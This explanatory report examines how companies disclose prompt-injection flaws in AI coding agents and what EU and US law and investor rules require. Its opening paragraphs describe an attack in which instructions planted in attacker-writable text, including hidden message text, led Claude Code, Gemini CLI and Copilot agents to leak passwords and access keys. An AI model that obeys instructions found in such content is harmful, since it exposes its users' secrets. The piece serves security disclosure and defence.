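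The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that three companies skipped this step for prompt-injection flaws in coding agents. The researcher Aonan Guan found he could hijack Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and the Copilot Agent from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. All three read text that outsiders can write, such as the title of a proposed change to a project's code. Guan put instructions in that text, and the agents leaked passwords or access keys. In the Copilot attack, he hid the instructions in a part of the message that the agent reads but the page doesn't display.

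The companies paid Guan small bounties but issued no advisory and no CVE number. Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity.

The main claim seems to be right, since SecurityWeek also reports that all three companies confirmed the findings. The headline's "kept quiet" is a little harsh on Anthropic, which expanded the security advice in its documentation and, according to SecurityWeek, put some protections in place. The Next Web says attackers are already exploiting such flaws, but it names no victim of the flaws in these three companies' products.

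Disclosing a security flaw matters most when customers install the software themselves. Many projects stay on one fixed version of a tool so that an update can't break anything. If Anthropic or Google fixes a flaw in the next version without disclosing it, those projects stay exposed and their scanners don't flag the old version. When the provider runs the software, as Microsoft does with Copilot, a fix reaches everyone at once. Disclosure is still useful then, because customers learn that they should check whether anyone exploited the flaw before the fix.

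The companies have a partial excuse. GitHub classed its flaw as a known limitation of the design, and a CVE number normally points to a version that fixes the problem. With prompt injection, there may be no such version. But a warning could still help customers without a complete fix, because they could take away the agent's access keys or stop it from running on text from strangers.

CVE numbers are not assigned consistently, even within one product. Google gave none to the Dialogflow flaw that Varonis found, but another flaw in Dialogflow CX, which could have let a logged-in user take over a whole project, did get one. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4764* (2026), an entry published on 11 June in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, says that Google patched this second flaw on 15 March 2026 and that customers need to do nothing. A flaw can therefore get a CVE number even when the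 provider makes the whole repair itself.

Sometimes whoever finds a flaw in an AI product publishes it when the provider has not. Microsoft reported on its website that it had found a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which could expose a project's secrets while reading untrusted text. Customers who follow only their provider's announcements could miss these reports.

### What the law requires

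The European Union's AI Act is the clearest attempt to make resistance to these attacks a legal duty. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand outsiders who try to change how they are used, what they produce or how well they work. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The general duty clearly covers a hidden instruction that changes a system's output, although the article does not name prompt injection.

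The EU has postponed these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products such as medical devices.

Most of the products in the attacks described so far, such as spam filters and general office assistants like Copilot, would not count as high-risk. Face recognition that picks people out of a crowd does count, but a phone's face unlock is exempt because it only confirms that the user is who she claims to be. Software that ranks job applicants also counts, so its provider would have to consider that an applicant might hide an instruction in a CV.

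The Act puts the main burden on whoever develops the high-risk system and sells it or uses it under its own name. If a recruitment firm builds such a tool on Google's platform, the burden normally falls on the firm, not Google. The firm would then have to show that the whole system withstands attacks, even though it can't inspect the model. To help with this, the Act requires suppliers of components to give the developer the information and technical access it needs. A business that only buys the finished tool has lighter duties, such as following the instructions and monitoring how it works.

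The United States has no comparable general law on the security of AI systems, but every state has a law requiring notification after a data breach. The details vary, but generally the business that owns the data must tell the people affected, and a supplier that holds the data on its behalf must tell the business. After the Drift breach, Salesloft likewise told Cloudflare, which then told its own customers.

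These laws cover only certain kinds of data, typically a name together with something like a social security number, a driving licence number or bank details. They often don't cover business contact details and software keys, which made up much of what Cloudflare lost. A company generally has to report a breach only once it knows, or has reason to believe, that somebody obtained the data, so a company that keeps poor logs may find less to report than a careful one that suffered the same attack.

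### What Alphabet and Meta tell investors

Shareholders also bear some of the cost of an attack. US law requires listed companies to describe their main risks every year and to report a security incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors.

In recent annual reports, Alphabet and Meta have both listed cybersecurity among the risks of their AI work, alongside many others such as harmful content, discrimination, defamation and copyright. Lawyers write these lists partly to protect the company from shareholders who might later complain that nobody warned them, so they have good reason to include every risk but little reason to rank them. Investors can't tell from these lists how often attacks on a company's AI succeed or what they cost.

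The Instagram takeovers happened in spring 2026, so Meta's report for that year, due in early 2027, will be the first in which the company could describe an attack through its own AI tool as a past event and not only a risk.
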